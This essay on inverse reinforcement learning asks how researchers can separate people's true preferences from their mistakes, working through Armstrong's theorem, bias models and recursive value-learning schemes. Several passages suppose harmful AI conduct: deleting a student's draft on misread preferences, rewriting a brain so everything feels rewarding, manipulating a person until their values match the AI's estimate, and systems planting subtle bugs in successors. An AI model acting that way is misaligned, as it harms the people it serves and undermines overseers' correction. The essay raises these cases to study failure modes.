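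People's small choices can be just as puzzling. In a well-known thought experiment, a diner offered salmon or steak orders salmon, then switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also has frogs' legs. Perhaps he reasoned that a restaurant serving frogs' legs must have a good chef who can be trusted with a steak. Without that explanation, the switch looks like a mistake, since he doesn't want frogs' legs and they shouldn't affect how he ranks the other two.

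Experiments have found that people's preferences shift systematically with the set of options on offer. *Rational inference of relative preferences* proposes that people judge how desirable an option is by comparing it with the others available at the time. On this theory, the choices that look irrational to someone who expects fixed utilities are rational. Researchers who assume different planners can therefore disagree about whether a single choice from a menu was a mistake.

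Perhaps a researcher could reduce the risk of error at the base level by claiming only that the smoker, during a craving, would rather have a cigarette than go without. That claim would be hard to get wrong, but when combining the preferences the researcher would still have to decide whether the craving should count, which requires some way of telling which momentary wants are mistakes. That is no easier to do in the combination rule than at the base level.

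*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city, who chooses between walking, a taxi and public transport without comparing every route their body could physically take. An observer who assumes that they compare all those routes may infer "pathologically wrong values" to explain what they do. This is a good reason to model people's plans in levels, but the observer still needs a planner for how people choose between a taxi and a bus, and for how they walk.

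### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about what an observer can infer from behaviour, and it doesn't show that people have no values. If we know only that a rectangle has an area of 12, we can't tell whether it measures 3 by 4 or 2 by 6, but it still has a definite length and width. Likewise, a person might want to win the race even if nothing they could do would prove it.

Armstrong's conclusions are sometimes milder than his titles. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he discusses addicts who prefer to stay addicted but who, if they had never started, would have preferred never to start. He says it's very hard to resolve such conflicts in a principled way by observing "base level human behaviour", but he doesn't deny that they can be resolved.

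A reader made a similar point to Steiner, adding that human evolution also suggests a good deal about what people probably want, and that researchers might learn more by studying human brains. Steiner replied that evolution is informative only to someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want. He seems right. Natural selection favours having many descendants, but few people would conclude that everyone who uses contraception is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise reject the idea that human goals roughly match what natural selection favours.

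Brains are more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have unless he holds the two remaining tens. The odds are against that, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and they compare cards. If she wants money, she may have gone by the odds and expected to win. But if she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, she may have gone by his confidence and expected to lose. Her two possible goals are exact opposites in this hand, and both lead her to call.

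Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head might be able to tell whether she wants the money or Bob. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is low, she seems to want Bob. So the theorem's limit on what can be inferred from behaviour needn't apply to evidence from inside the agent. But this works only if the part of the algorithm labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, so a researcher would have to decide what each one stands for.

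Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that takes in the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. His question seems like the right one for any new kind of evidence, because such a function would serve much the same purpose as an assumed planner.

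The person might also have no preference at the lowest level. A reader of Armstrong's button example compared the agent to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until someone presses the button on the end. It would be odd to ask what the pen wants. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially those people haven't thought about much, behave rather like his agent, since they are swayed by considerations that may or may not be relevant to what people value. But the comparison seems apt for the smallest parts of a plan, such as tensing a muscle at 9% intensity. People can have values without having them at every level, so a scheme that starts too low may have to invent values they don't have.

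The possibility that values exist weakens the objection, because it lets researchers hope for better evidence than behaviour, but they still need an assumption at the base level. If a person's values are facts about their brain, researchers must assume something about which facts those are. If values depend partly on how someone chooses to interpret the person, as Steiner believes, researchers must choose an interpretation.

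### Three ways to answer a regress

The same difficulty arises whenever one claim rests on another, because we can ask for a reason for each reason someone gives. Philosophers since the ancient sceptics have recognised three ways to respond. The person can stop at a claim they don't defend, let their claims support one another in a circle, or keep giving new reasons for ever.

A researcher who stops at the lowest level assumes a planner for it, perhaps one where people rarely make mistakes in some kinds of choice, and accepts that any error in this assumption will carry over to everything above. This may be respectable if the assumption is good and the researcher is open about it.

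If the levels support one another, the researcher can also use higher levels to correct lower ones. For example, a driver who practises every evening and is miserable after each defeat probably isn't running wide for fun. Correcting levels this way gives up premise 2, since the planner for a level no longer comes only from the level below. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in his series, Steiner acknowledges and accepts roughly this kind of circularity. He counts it as bad behaviour for an AI to model people in ways that their own meta-preferences disapprove of, although the AI has to model people to find out what those meta-preferences are. But agreement between levels can't be enough by itself, because a reading that reverses both the driver's wants and the planner at every level is just as consistent as the plausible one.

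If the levels went on forever, every level would have another below it whose preferences explain its mistakes. A human being doesn't have that many levels. The driver's plan to win ends, a few levels down, in movements of his arms. Below these are nerves and chemical reactions, which a scientist can describe in ever greater detail, but they aren't things the driver wants. A finite brain can also hold only finitely many preferences.

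Even if the levels went on without end, a recursive scheme could not use them, because it has to finish level k − 1 before starting level k and would have nowhere to begin. A researcher could stop after many levels, but would then have to assume something about the lowest level they reached. That assumption would make little difference at the top if each level passed on only half of the influence of the one below, because about 0.1% would be left after ten levels. But nothing guarantees that the influence fades. For example, whether the driver was trying to stay on the racing line is a question about the lowest level of his plan, and the answer changes what we can infer from his defeats about his wish to win.

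## Fixing the lowest level by assumption or by other evidence

Since the levels have to stop somewhere, a researcher can try to choose a good stopping point. They could list the mistakes psychologists have described, have a program learn the mistakes, examine the person's brain, or start from inborn drives and feelings.

All of these need assumptions, some factual and some normative. The assumption that people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it is factual, because an experiment could show it to be false. An assumption about which choices count as mistakes is normative, and no such experiment could confirm it. As a rough test, an assumption is normative if two observers can disagree about it while agreeing on all the facts about a person's brain, what he does and what he would do in other situations. For example, they could agree on all of this about a smoker and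 still disagree about whether his cravings count as wants.

### Writing the biases down

Evans and colleagues built a planner that allows for two specific failings, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A person who discounts hyperbolically treats a utility U that is d steps away as if it were worth

U / (1 + kd)

where k, which is zero or more, sets how much delay matters. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow only 55, so the person takes the $100. From 30 days before, the two sums are worth about 3.23 and 3.44, so the same person would rather wait the extra day. They change their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

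The formula also explains why the character who set off for a vegetarian café ended up in a doughnut shop. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her, the doughnuts are worth 6, and k is 1. At the start, the café is five steps away and the shop three, so they are worth about 1.67 and 1.5, and she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call such a walker naive because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A sophisticated walker does, and takes the longer route.

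An observer who knows k can use the walker's route to estimate how much she values the café relative to the doughnuts. On these distances, a naive walker will set out for the café and then stop at the shop only if the café is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnuts. If k were 2, the range would be about 1.6 to 5. Because the range depends on k, Evans and colleagues' program infers the utilities, the strength of discounting, the walker's beliefs and the amount of noise together, giving more weight to combinations that make the observed steps more likely.

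The researchers checked the program against human judges. In one test, participants who knew nothing about the character's tastes or knowledge explained the two walks in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. For example, some thought the walker on the longer route had been heading for a noodle shop and hadn't known it was closed. The program agreed with the participants about the three leading kinds of explanation, but this is modest support, because the researchers had sorted the answers into only four kinds, one of which was "other".

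In another test, 50 participants saw three walks by the same character, who ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought so. A version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. Still, if they had just counted choices, nearly all of them should have said doughnuts.

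None of this settles whether the walker made a mistake. When she is at the door of the shop, the model's undiscounted utility is higher for the café, and its discounted utility is higher for the doughnuts. An observer who says she prefers the café has decided that the undiscounted utilities are what she values and that discounting is a flaw in how she pursues them. Another observer could say that she values the present more than the future and got what she wanted, and both would predict the same steps. Agreement with human judges shows only that the program separates preferences from mistakes roughly as people do, and Evans and colleagues would like a better standard.

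A researcher can also assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

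When an agent's bias is modeled correctly, though, its behavior can reveal more about its preferences than perfectly rational behavior would. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent standing near a hole, with one reward on each side. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot tell which one it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

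### Better models of human choice

More recent models describe in more detail how people compare options. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) imagine that 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, 40% choose London with coffee. The noisy formula can't produce this increase, because under it an extra option always makes every existing share smaller.

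In this model, people don't know exactly how much they would like each option. They have a rough estimate of its overall value and rough comparisons between the options on each attribute, and they choose whatever looks best given both. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which is some reason to think that London with coffee is a good trip. So the extra choices for London can come from people with stable tastes making sensible use of poor information.

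De Peuter and colleagues tested the model on people's choices among hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. It predicted all four sets of choices better than the noisy formula did. A statistical model that learns from the data how the available options change each attribute's weight did even better on districts and cars. Combining the two models gave better predictions than the statistical model alone on everything except cars.

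This could matter for language models, since some developers have trained them on human comparisons using a two-option version of the noisy formula. But a model can predict choices better without revealing what people want. De Peuter and colleagues acknowledge that they assume stable preferences, which nobody can observe, behind the choices. Other researchers have taken the same reversals as evidence that people have no stable preferences. The 2026 study of film-watchers by Abdel Sadek and colleagues relies on a comparable assumption about how people learn what they like.

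A written model of biases makes the normative assumption explicit, so a critic can point to the term in the formula that they disagree with. But a recursive scheme that started from such a model would still pass the model author's view of what counts as a bias up to every higher level.

### Learning the biases from data

Psychologists probably haven't found every bias, and a given person won't have all of them to the same degree. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner instead of writing it down. They simulated agents moving around small grids, where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. One agent was optimal and five had biases: two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. Each also had a version whose choices were noisy. The planner was a neural network that took a grid and its rewards as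 input and produced a policy.

This is impossible without further assumptions, because of the theorem that any wants fit any behaviour. Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. This assumption rules out some absurd planners but not the anti-rational one, so they tried two ways of adding to it.

One program was given the agent's true rewards on 7,000 grids. It learned the agent's planner from these grids, then used that planner to infer the rewards on another 1,000. The other program was given no rewards and relied on the assumption that the agent was close to optimal. It first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted its planner and its reward estimates together until they fitted the agent's behaviour.

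Each method's score is the true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards. The table gives the average score over all 12 agents, as a share of the maximum.

| How the program got its planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the agent was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy choice | 79.7% |
| Learned it from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
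| Learned it without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases clearly helped, and so did the extra assumption. Without the optimal start, the program inferred almost worthless rewards, even though this version best predicted what the agents would do when the walls of the grid moved. It got 72% of the optimal agent's actions right, against 64% for the version with the optimal start, and it also did better for all five biased agents.

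When the agent really was optimal, an exact planner that assumed so earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the neural network that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9%. But when the agent chose with noise, which made the planner's assumption false, the same planner earned only 8.7%.

Shah and colleagues tested only simulated agents, and they doubt that people plan in the same way across different kinds of task. Someone who is careful with a shopping list, for example, may be reckless with a mortgage. This is a problem for a recursive scheme that would learn how a person errs in small tasks and assume the same errors in large ones.

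A researcher could try the first method on the racing driver by paying him to stay on a painted line in an empty car park. If he still runs wide, he probably steers badly. But the researcher knows the driver's reward in this test only by assuming that he wants the money more than he wants to take wide corners. Most people would accept this assumption, and it is much smaller than a full list of human biases, but it is still normative. So is the assumption that people are close to optimal. Learning from data removes the need to describe each mistake in advance, but somebody still has to assume either what the person wanted in a few cases or that people usually get what they want.

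### Looking inside the person

Armstrong's alternative is to read preferences from the mental models a person uses, where the theorem about behaviour needn't apply. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, he writes out an algorithm for the poker player who might want either Bob's money or Bob. She estimates her chance of winning as

P(win) = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

where h₁ is an estimate based on the cards, h₂ is an estimate based on Bob's manner, and a, between 0 and 1, is how much she relies on the cards. She then compares the result with 0.5. Suppose the cards suggest a 95% chance of winning, while Bob's confidence suggests 20%. This gives four simple versions of her:

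| Her rule | What she relies on | P(win) | What she does | What she seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call if P(win) is above 0.5 | The cards | 0.95 | Calls | Money |
| Call if P(win) is above 0.5 | Bob's manner | 0.20 | Folds | Money |
| Call if P(win) is below 0.5 | The cards | 0.95 | Folds | Bob |
| Call if P(win) is below 0.5 | Bob's manner | 0.20 | Calls | Bob |

Each action appears once with each goal, so the only reliable sign of what she wants is whether the rule says "above" or "below".

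This still depends on what the parts of the algorithm represent. The estimate h₁ rises as her cards improve, so its meaning is fairly clear. All we know about h₂ is that it changes with how confident Bob appears. If she thinks Bob is a good bluffer, she may take his confidence as a sign that his hand is weak. A number we took for pessimism would then represent optimism, and her apparent goal would reverse.

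Armstrong suggests looking at how each part connects to everything else. If h₂ changes in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or also takes Alice's own cards into account, it is probably an estimate of who will win. He applies the same idea to Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which word on the table it refers to. Bob says "aquatic" and means "dolphin", but Alice guesses "New York", which is on the coast. Suppose her model of how Bob associates words is terrible and gets worse with every round. If it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, it makes more sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing than that she is trying to lose, as the smaller model alone might suggest.

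This seems right, and it would help us interpret the driver's steering. If something in his brain compares the car's position with the racing line and tries to close the gap, he is steering badly, but if it compares the position with a wider line, he is going where he means to go.

The method needs far better evidence about brains than a researcher is likely to have. Armstrong mentions fMRI, a kind of brain scan, which can show to some extent how a brain handles particular concepts. But evidence that a region responds to the thought of money is far from enough to show whether the brain ranks one thing above or below another. Brains also represent preferences that their owners don't hold. When a racing driver imagines how pleased his rival would be to win, his brain contains a model in which the rival's victory is good, and a researcher would have to know that the model was of someone else.

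Even with a perfect reading of the driver's brain, we would still have to assume that he wants what he labels as better in his own mental models. Someone could object that his real wants are the ones he would have after therapy, or the ones that actually determine his actions. Armstrong's approach therefore still needs a normative assumption, but it replaces many separate judgements about mistakes with one fairly plausible judgement and many factual questions about the brain. It looks like the most promising way to fix the lowest level in principle, though it may be the hardest to carry out.

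### Starting from drives

The lowest level may instead consist of things people are born wanting. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) proposes that the brain arranges values in three layers. Basic values, at the bottom, are experiences with a built-in good or bad quality, such as eating, pain, admiration and rejection. People acquire contextual values, the middle layer, because they lead to basic values in a particular setting. Ultimate values, at the top, are abstract goals that a person pursues everywhere.

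Rigoli illustrates this with Alexander the Great, who chooses between a life of conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each life implies a different action in each place, and each action has some probability of bringing a basic reward:

| Place | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | Charge the enemy, 0.9 | Flee, 0.2 | Flee, 0.2 |
| Palace | Motivate the nobles, 0.4 | Talk to philosophers, 0.4 | Drink, 0.6 |
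| Public square | Parade, 0.9 | Talk to philosophers, 0.5 | Court women, 0.3 |

If Alexander spends equal time in each place, conquest brings a reward about 73% of the time and the other two lives about 37%. He chooses conquest and pursues it even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Rigoli thinks people do this because following one general rule is much easier than working out the best action in every situation.

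This is structured like a recursive scheme, with inborn values at the base. But in Rigoli's theory, an ultimate value that starts as a means becomes an end. Once Alexander has settled on conquest, he wants it for its own sake, and people sometimes die for such values. An AI that knew only his basic values might offer him admiration without any conquering. That would satisfy him if his attachment to conquest is a mistake about how to get the old values, but not if conquest has become a new value. The theory's account of how the attachment arises is consistent with both readings.

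Drives can also misfire, as in Rigoli's example of someone with an alcohol addiction whose ultimate value is to look after family relationships. When this person is abstaining, or sees something connected with alcohol, the attraction of a drink overwhelms them. The reward from drinking is real, so a scheme that counted every built-in reward as a value would count this one too. Rigoli excludes it by saying that ultimate values are those a person would pursue in ideal conditions, without the influence of such cues. This is a sensible way to describe addiction, but someone has to decide which conditions are ideal. Hunger is also an internal cue, for example, yet few people think they judge the value of food better when they are full.

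Rigoli is trying to explain human motivation, not to tell an AI how to resolve a conflict between cravings and family. He also acknowledges that his model reduces basic values to reward and punishment, so it can't distinguish one kind of good experience from another.

### Starting from feelings

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, which is concerned with AI, Sotala (2016) argues that choices are a poor guide to values because they leave out what goes on inside the person. In one experiment, young children chose between pointing at a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and received the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats, even though they understood the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from the outcome would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

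Sotala suggests that values are concepts to which the brain has attached a good or bad feeling because similar situations brought rewards or punishments in the past. An AI could identify a person's sources of reward, map the feelings attached to each concept, and use the map to rank outcomes. When it was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it. On its own, this last step might favour rewriting the person's brain so that everything felt rewarding, so Sotala adds that the AI's actions should have to be acceptable under the person's present values.

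Neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it, and each can occur without the other, so the map has to use one of them as its evidence. Sotala concentrates on liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture and bases it on an intuition about which values are important to us. The intuition is a good one and would give the right answer about a smoker who still wants cigarettes but no longer enjoys them, but it is itself a judgement of the kind that separates preferences from mistakes.

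Feelings can be unreliable too, as one of Sotala's examples shows. Someone afraid of snakes turns down invitations to the zoo. They eventually become anxious about any situation where they might be invited, and then about situations that might lead to those. Sotala uses this to show that feelings spread from one situation to another much as values do in reinforcement learning. But by his definition, the anxiety about invitations is now one of the person's values, while a therapist would treat it as part of the problem. A familiar street can also feel threatening to someone walking alone at night, and the researcher has to decide whether their feeling at night or by day is the better guide. Sotala accepts that his framework doesn't yet fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

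Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, argues that people who want to align AI with human values are still confused about what those values are. His *Values, Valence, and Alignment* draws on work by the philosopher Peter Carruthers to propose that values are rooted in valence, the good or bad quality of an experience. Steven Byrnes later argued similarly in *Valence & Normativity* that desires, preferences and values are all built from valence, but he added that understanding valence wouldn't tell us everything about them. This qualification matters for the lowest level because the smoker's craving and his wish to quit would both be built from valence. If the craving has more of it on most days, a researcher who only added up valence would rank smoking above quitting.

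Starting from feelings still has some merit. An observer needs a planner to interpret an action, because the action can fail to achieve what the person wanted. Pain isn't an attempt to achieve anything, so a researcher who could detect it directly might not need a planner at the lowest level. They would need to know which brain states are painful, which is a factual question, and they would have to assume that people's values come down to pleasure and pain. Many people reject that assumption. A marathon runner may care far more about finishing than about how the race feels, and an AI that made her stop at mile twenty to spare her pain would have to explain why she was wrong.

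### How much damage a wrong planner does

If every starting point involves assumptions that may be wrong, the size of the resulting error becomes important. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this mathematically. Let p be the planner a researcher assumes, q the true planner and R the person's true reward function. The researcher observes the behaviour q(R) and looks for a reward function R̂ that would explain it:

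p(R̂) = q(R)

With unlimited data, they will find one if it exists. The wrong planner is harmless if R̂ always ranks policies in the same order as R. Provided that p would give the right ranking when it was correct, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong planner is harmless exactly when

q(R) = p(t(R)) for every R

where t is some change to reward functions that never affects the ranking, such as doubling every reward. In other words, the true planner has to behave just like the assumed one with a harmlessly altered reward.

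The noise parameter α is a simple example. Raising it has the same effect on behaviour as scaling up every reward, so a researcher who assumes the wrong α will get the strength of every preference wrong by the same factor, but will still rank everything correctly.

This harmless error can become harmful in a recursive scheme, because the scheme combines preferences from different situations by their strength. Suppose a person chooses carefully when planning evenings out (α = 2) and carelessly at the sweet counter (α = 0.5). Their liking for dancing has a strength of 1 and their liking for sweets a strength of 2. A researcher who assumes α = 1 in both situations will infer a strength of 2 for dancing and 1 for sweets. Each local preference still has the right direction, but the combined utility function ranks an evening with only dancing above an evening with only sweets, although the person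 prefers the sweets.

Skalse and Abate also show that coarser evidence can't correct a mistake in interpreting the evidence it derives from. Suppose a researcher misunderstands how a person's judgements of actions depend on rewards, and so would infer the wrong rewards even from a complete list of how good the person judges each action to be. If the person's actions follow from those judgements, observing the actions instead won't correct the mistake. The result is about evidence, so it doesn't directly prove that errors pass from lower levels to higher ones in a recursive scheme, but it suggests that a researcher who misreads someone's mental models shouldn't expect that person's behaviour to correct the error.

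Exact harmlessness is a strict standard, and a researcher might be content with a small error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, the same two researchers find that even this is hard to guarantee, because a very mild fault in the planner can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. The noisy formula shows one way this can happen. If someone chooses the better of two options with probability P, and α is 1, the gap in utility is

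ln(P / (1 − P))

At P = 99.9% the gap is about 6.9, and at P = 99.9999% it is about 13.8. The two people's choices differ less than once in a thousand times, yet one seems to care twice as much as the other. A slight habit of double-checking could account for the difference. Near even odds, a bias that moves P from 51% to 49% reverses the inferred preference.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this work and aims to find out how far researchers would have to correct a faulty planner before they could trust the results. It also discusses earlier research on cases where the observer is wrong about which options a person is choosing from, a mistake that can be catastrophic.

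Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They agree that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if the biases are constructed to do so. But they also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. Halving the planner's error would then halve the largest possible error in the reward, so better models of human choice would be useful even if they remained imperfect.

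To use this guarantee, a researcher has to know roughly how far the assumed planner is from the true one. Better experiments can help with factual questions, such as how steeply people discount the future, but they can't settle whether the driver takes corners wide out of clumsiness or preference. Researchers who disagree about that will measure the error against different ideas of the true planner.

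## Letting the levels correct one another, or giving up a single utility function

Researchers who can't agree on a planner for the lowest level could stop treating any level as basic. They would use what a driver seems to want from the race to judge what he wants on the bends, and vice versa, keeping every judgement open to revision. This approach accepts circular reasoning to avoid a regress, and it abandons the rule that each level's planner comes only from the level below.

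The same difficulty arises at the top of a scheme. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) asks how a machine could learn its final values, since judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. Meta-preferences could supply that standard, but people can have preferences about their meta-preferences too.

### Generators and patches

Charlie Steiner gives the example of someone who watches a lot of random YouTube videos and would rather not want to. They may also have feelings about that wish, and feelings about those feelings, but no mind can hold infinitely many of these levels. One possible response is that people only ever compute a few levels, so a machine should copy exactly those. Steiner wants to avoid this because it leads to the conclusion that a value learner should just imitate people perfectly.

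He describes two alternatives. In the first, each level generates the level below it. One mind computes all the levels, so instead of working up through them, the researcher looks for a fixed point, a state that a process leaves unchanged. For example, if the process is "halve the number and add one", the fixed point is 2. Here the fixed point would be a set of standards that remains acceptable when judged by those same standards. Ideally, applying them to easy cases would also give verdicts similar to people's.

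In the second approach, which Steiner prefers, the researcher starts with a rough account of what the person wants and uses the higher levels, the meta-preferences, to correct it, so that the corrections shrink quickly. Suppose the first correction changes the weight of a preference by 0.4, and each later one is at most a quarter of the one before. All the later corrections together can change the weight by at most about 0.13, so the researcher can stop early and know roughly how much is missing. The corrections can also come from different parts of an untidy model of the person, whereas the first approach uses the same model for every question.

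To show what a patch might look like, Steiner imagines asking an AI what people want, and then what they would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would answer the second question by adjusting its first answer, using its existing ideas about self-improvement, rather than by simulating anyone's moral growth. We do much the same when we ask ourselves what a better person would do. Steiner admits that the AI's concepts might be alien to us, and that we might want it to simulate reflection more explicitly.

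If the corrections shrink quickly, the answer stays close to the rough account, which is only good if the rough account was good. A scheme that looks for a fixed point can move much further from the rough account, whether that account was good or bad.

### Values that endorse one another

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong lets higher-order preferences overrule lower ones, and counts something as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one at some level. The lower preference can still prevail. For example, many people think their choice between two options shouldn't depend on options they don't take. Someone who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks this rule, because they would have chosen differently if the largest piece weren't there. A preference one level above the rule can then overrule it and let the cake choice stand. Armstrong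 allows one more level after that and stops, because he isn't sure that an unlimited number would converge.

A later scheme of his dispenses with strict ranks. It gives each value a weight from 0 to 100, and each value also endorses or rejects reward functions and other values, on a scale from −1 to 1. The strength of a reward function R is roughly

Σᵥ w(v) × e(v, R)

where w(v) is the weight of value v and e(v, R) is how far v endorses R. For example, suppose that "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 60 and fully endorses a reward for slimness, while "I'm not worried about my weight" has a weight of 20 and fully rejects it. The reward for slimness then has a strength of 40. If the second value had a weight of 90, the strength would fall to zero but no further, because someone who doesn't care about their weight isn't trying to get fat.

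Values that endorse one another can form loops. Armstrong rules out self-endorsement and deals with longer loops by putting the values in order and letting each one affect only those after it. He repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Suppose honesty starts with a weight of 10 and friendship with 4, and each endorses the other at 0.5. If honesty comes first, it stays at 10 and raises friendship to 9. If friendship comes first, it stays at 4 and raises honesty to 12. The averages are 11 for honesty and 6.5 for friendship.

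If the two values kept adjusting each other, honesty would settle at 16 and friendship at 12, so Armstrong's result isn't a fixed point. But his method gives an answer even when mutual adjustment would never settle. If each value endorsed the other at 1, their weights would grow without limit, whereas his averages would be 12 and 9. He says there is no real insight in this part of the scheme, which he designed to be adequate rather than elegant. A reader proposed using more and more levels, each endorsing or rejecting values on the level below, and taking the limit, but noticed that the answer might never settle because it could alternate between odd and even numbers of levels.

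Some people's values may have no stable account. Armstrong imagines someone who hates being told what to do and rejects whatever account of their values an AI computes. He suggests that the AI might as well ignore the objection if the person would object equally to every account.

The opposite wish, that a person's values agree with the AI's account of them, may be more dangerous. Suppose the AI expects a value to end up with a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and so gives it 5. The person will disagree with the AI whichever weight they end up with. The wish for agreement then gives the AI a reason to manipulate them until the weight really is 5. Agreement between levels is therefore not enough, since an AI can also produce it by changing the person.

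### The driver again

The racing driver can show how far mutual correction might help with the lowest level. The following equations are an invented illustration, not part of Armstrong's or Steiner's work. Let w₁ be the estimated strength of the driver's wish to win and w₂ the estimated strength of his wish to stay on the racing line. A negative w₂ means that he prefers to take corners wide. Suppose that

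w₁ = 1 + 0.5w₂

w₂ = b + 0.5w₁

The 1 is what the researcher would conclude about winning from other evidence, such as the driver's hours of practice. b is what they would conclude from the bends alone, and it is negative because the driver often runs wide. The 0.5s are there because someone who wants to win has a reason to stay on the racing line, and someone who tries to stay on it probably wants to win.

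If b = −0.2, the researcher starts with 1 and −0.2. Putting these into the right-hand sides gives 0.9 and 0.3, and repeating the step gives 1.15 and 0.25. The numbers settle at w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The bends alone suggested that the driver slightly prefers wide corners, but the rest of the evidence reversed that judgement, so his wide corners now look like mistakes.

If b = −0.8, the numbers settle at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.4. The driver still seems to like wide corners and now also to care less about winning. The dividing line is b = −0.5, where w₂ settles at zero.

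This improves on a scheme that never revises its lowest level, because the researcher can be quite wrong about b, say −0.4 instead of −0.1, and still conclude that the driver wants to stay on the line. But the value of b depends on the planner they assumed for the bends. A researcher who thinks that people rarely run wide by accident might start at −0.8 and wouldn't recommend steering lessons, while one who thinks that clumsiness is common might start at −0.2 and would recommend them.

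The researcher also needs the starting judgements because consistency alone can't determine the estimates. Without them, if each estimate just copied the other, any number would be consistent as long as both estimates shared it. The reversed driver, who wants to lose, also passes the test. With starting judgements of −1 and 0.2, the estimates settle at −1.2 and −0.4.

### Learning when any feedback may be wrong

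Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wants a learner that can correct mistakes at every level, including mistakes about how to learn. His research agenda, *Learning Normativity* (2020), uses language as its main example. Children learn to speak correctly even though they hear plenty of mistakes, adults sometimes give them wrong corrections, and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. They can also become better speakers than their teachers.

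Demski describes a regress much like the one at the base level. We don't know how to write down human values, so we want a machine to learn them, but then we have to specify how it should learn. We could have it learn that too, but then we would have to specify how it should learn to learn. He thinks each step makes some progress but leaves a new specification problem. His answer is to have one learner handle all the levels, so that what it learns at one level helps at the others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at nearly all of them.

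He wants such a learner to be able to reinterpret what people tell it. It might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". But a learner that can reinterpret everything could also explain away any correction.

His first attempt uses quantilizers, programs that optimise only mildly. A quantilizer starts with a range of plans that are probably safe, ranks them by a score, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans would be catastrophic. If the program picks from the top 1%, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1%, even if every catastrophic plan is in that top 1%.

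In Demski's recursive version, the program chooses among whole systems. Each system contains a solution to the original problem, its own way of scoring systems, and its own criterion for which systems are safe. The chosen systems then supply the scores and the safe range for the next round, and the process repeats until another round would change nothing. The result is again a fixed point, and Demski warns that there will be "lots of crazy fixed points". Later rounds also can't fully correct the initial range of systems, because a harmful system in it could plant subtle bugs in its successors and then disappear.

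In his revision, *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), people supply the first scoring rule and the first range of safe systems. The first round takes their feedback literally, but later rounds can interpret it more intelligently. For instance, if someone accidentally marks a good answer as bad, the first round will avoid that answer, but a later one may treat the mark as a mistake. Each round draws its systems separately, so no system judges itself.

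Demski identifies serious problems with this version too. The risk of catastrophe accumulates, so a limit of 1% per round adds up to 100% after a hundred rounds and guarantees nothing. In a follow-up comment, he suggests requiring each round to halve the risk, which would keep the total below 2%. But the systems themselves would estimate the risk, so the first one would already have to be good at recognising catastrophes. Demski also expects many value systems to be equally consistent, each with its own basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the process ends up there. The starting range therefore has to be inside the right basin already.

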